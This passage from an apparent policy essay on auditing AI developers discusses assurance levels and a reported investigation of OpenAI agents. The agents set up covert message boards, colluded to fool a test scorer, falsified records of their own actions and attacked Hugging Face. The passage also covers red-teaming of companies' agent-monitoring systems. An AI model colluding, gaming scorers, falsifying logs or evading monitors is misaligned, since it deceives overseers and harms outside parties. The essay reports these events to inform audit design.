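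| 4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of the hardware | Only that nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Rival governments could rely on it to verify a treaty |

An auditor below level 3 can find mistakes but will probably miss a planned deception. Birch, the invented company that skipped two quarterly reviews, would have no minutes for them, and a level 1 auditor who asked for the minutes would notice. If Birch had forged the minutes, a level 2 auditor might hear a conflicting account in an interview, but only a level 3 auditor, who can keep reading internal messages, would be likely to uncover the forgery.

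In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 audits were possible immediately and expected level 2 audits to be possible by the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 need tools that aren't ready, such as records that prove what a company's chips have computed. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some of the researchers work for groups that could do the audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, but they concede that some other industries wouldn't call a level 1 review, the cheapest kind, an audit.

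### Where a yearly Illinois audit falls

The Illinois Act doesn't specify an assurance level. Its audit is hard to place on the scale because it focuses on the company's conduct, while a level 1 review focuses on one AI system. Overall, the audit is at about level 1.

The examination of records could reach level 2, because an Illinois auditor can ask for whatever materials are reasonably necessary, follow a release decision through emails and minutes, and seek interviews in several departments. The $2 million fee in the rough budget for Birch is also in the level 2 range.

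An Illinois audit could examine the models less thoroughly than a level 1 audit. A level 1 auditor runs private tests on the model, but an Illinois auditor might never use it. The Act also doesn't require the level 2 checks, in which the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the company released the same model it tested. A company that tested one version and released another could therefore get a clean report if its paperwork matched.

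A reader who sees only that a developer "substantially complied" should therefore assume that the test results came from the company and the auditor believed them. A thorough auditor could reach level 2, especially if it tested the model to check a public safety claim. No auditor can reach level 3 under the Act, because that level requires someone other than the developer to pay, an oversight body to read the unredacted report, and the auditor to watch major decisions as the company makes them.

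A higher level is not always more useful, because the levels describe how confident an auditor is in an answer, not whether the auditor asked a useful question. An auditor could spend six months on the records of Alder, the invented company with the textbook biology quiz, and be very confident that Alder gave the quiz but still not know what its model can do.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organized joint projects to cheat on the test. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

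Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could have solved as instructed. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They spent much of their effort trying to get around a check on how they had reached their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented this check. Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

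These details are public because OpenAI let three investigators onto its premises, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They planned to stay for two days. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more. The investigators wrote in their first report that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the transcripts were.

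On a second visit, the investigators checked how complete their transcripts were. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board, identified 15 that concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. They found only three in the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and found roughly 30%. It then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. METR estimated that the combined set contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

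Audit designers can learn from that check. OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, a reasonable method that still missed most of the relevant activity. The investigators discovered this only because they had a second source to compare the transcripts with. An auditor who has only what the company provides can't tell whether it covers 30% or 90% of the relevant activity.

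OpenAI also had a large say in what the investigators could ask. It chose the dates the investigation would cover, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI requested, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior. That question was fair, but it also suited the company. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behavior arose in training, or whether the planned fixes were adequate.

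METR had wanted a broader investigation. The Decoder reports that METR's proposal for investigating such incidents, published before it went to OpenAI, included tracing the misbehavior to particular training runs and judging the developer's countermeasures. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI agreed to something closer to the narrower first investigation that METR had suggested for getting basic facts out quickly.

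The investigators disclosed two other weaknesses. They had too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. This pressure came from needing the company's permission to return, not from fees, since METR took no payment from OpenAI. A legal right of access would mostly remove it.

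### Tests of the companies' own monitoring

AI companies use automated systems to monitor their own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week attempt to find weaknesses in OpenAI's system. From July 21 to August 11, David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation and the monitoring system's settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the system covered and whether an agent could, in principle, defeat it.

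METR found that OpenAI's internal monitoring system had incomplete coverage and several previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI has since said that it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI reports that it has also extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of its most capable models.

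The reviewers examined the system only as it stood on July 21, not the changes already under way. The system may have improved since then, but OpenAI's fixes could also be weaker than it believes. A follow-up would settle this, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it has preliminarily agreed to another monitoring assessment by METR.

Rein, a METR employee, also spent three weeks in March testing Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes his assignment as imagining he was an evil version of Claude. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic has patched some of the vulnerabilities he found, and that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6.

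The two reviews are too different to show whether Anthropic's monitoring is better than OpenAI's. Rein tested only part of Anthropic's system, and METR judged the results against the claims in Anthropic's risk report, while the OpenAI exercise assessed coverage and resistance to attack. The more solid finding is that one or two skilled people found real faults at both companies in three weeks, after the companies' own engineers had missed them.

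In a less intrusive kind of review, outsiders read a company's analysis and criticize its argument. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* does this for an OpenAI study of a training mistake. OpenAI had accidentally let its grading process take account of models' written reasoning, which could teach models to hide their plans. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. Such reviews are cheap and companies should commission more of them, but they can do little to show whether a company has left out an inconvenient fact.

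### What secrecy protects and what it hides

The kind of audit Illinois requires poses little danger to model weights, though developers object that auditors could expose them to theft or leak trade secrets. A level 1 auditor only needs to send questions to a model, and a level 2 auditor can study some of its internals on the developer's own computers. METR's investigators couldn't run the main model behind the July attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

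Trade secrets are a more serious concern. A transcript of an agent's reasoning may reveal how the company trained it, and an auditor who visits several developers could unintentionally carry ideas between them. Companies already have ways to limit these risks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior in its models. OpenAI screens the Transluce staff for security problems and conflicts of interest, and they work on its premises with devices it provides.

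Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarize what the company won't share. The July investigation casts doubt on the second idea. METR's AI assistants overlooked a large amount of data in one draft chart, reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist, and described a plainly deceptive action too charitably. METR caught these errors because it could check the original material.

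Working on site barely hinders auditors, since they see the same evidence they would see elsewhere. Limits on note-taking, which Illinois allows, could seriously hinder them. METR had to match tens of thousands of messages with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and its AI assistants produced over a thousand pages of analysis. Nobody could do that from memory. A developer can let auditors take notes but require that the notes stay on site.

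METR also needed a lot of computing power. It used about $400,000 of OpenAI's services in six days, free of charge, and OpenAI raised its processing limit tenfold between the first visit and the last. That sum is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire level 1 audit. Illinois gives the auditor a right to materials but doesn't mention the computing power to analyze them, so a developer could comply by delivering more text than the auditor's staff could read.

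Redaction is harder to defend, because it limits what everyone else can check. METR included more than 100 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning in its private report, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR paraphrased others, marking the parts it wasn't sure it understood. It left out at least one because a paraphrase would have suggested more certainty than METR had. Readers have to trust METR's interpretation of the excerpts it didn't quote.

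METR opened the report by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement reveals no company secrets, and it tells readers what they most need to know about redactions, which is whether they affect the conclusions. In Illinois, the developer describes and justifies its own redactions. The state could add a statement from the auditor on whether those redactions affect the audit's conclusions.

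The November agreements with outside evaluators contain other limits. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for access, disputes and publication. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

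One argument for that last rule is that a single employee's remark may be wrong. But suppose one of Alder's biologists tells an evaluator that everyone in the laboratory thinks the quiz is useless. Under such terms, the public might learn only that Alder had declined to confirm something.

Transluce accepted a stricter limit and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. About 95% of the agents in the July attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. METR could have published very little about those agents under Transluce's terms.

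OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo negotiated a similar right to explain the limits on its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4 Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this.

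A right to complain in public is useful, but it doesn't produce the missing evidence or give anyone outside the company and its board access to the full findings. Letting a regulator read the unredacted report would protect trade secrets almost as well as keeping it private, and would give the regulator the power to challenge bad redactions. Neither these pilots nor the Illinois Act provides for this access.

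### What a compliance audit would have caught

An Illinois auditor might have found the incomplete monitoring at OpenAI, but only if the company had made a firm promise about monitoring. If a developer's framework promised to monitor all internal use of its most capable models, for example, an auditor could pick 25 agent runs at random and ask for the monitoring record of each. If the system missed 15% of runs, there is about a 98% chance that at least one record would be missing. This is ordinary audit work that requires no expertise in AI safety, but the auditor needs a complete list of runs to sample from.

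If the developer had promised only to "maintain monitoring appropriate to the risk", the same auditor would see a working system and probably look no further. The vulnerabilities would be harder to find under either wording. A weakness that no agent has exploited leaves no trace in the records, so someone with access to the code and some skill at attacking software has to search for it. Illinois doesn't require such a search, but a developer could promise one in its framework, and the auditor would then check that it happened.

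A yearly audit would almost certainly not have prevented the July attack, which took less than a week from the first messages on the agents' message board to the end of the intrusion. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught it either, because the behavior arose much earlier in development. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. An evaluator inside the company might have noticed the boards during those two months and asked what the agents would do with them in a hacking test. But OpenAI's own staff were there too, so an evaluator's presence would have been no guarantee.

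After the attack, an Illinois auditor could have checked whether OpenAI followed the incident procedures in its framework and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk were misleading. METR did neither, and it did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication. Confirming that report's claims was outside the agreed scope. The investigators can explain in detail how 700 agents came to attack another company, but they weren't asked to find out who at OpenAI approved the test or whether that person followed the rules.
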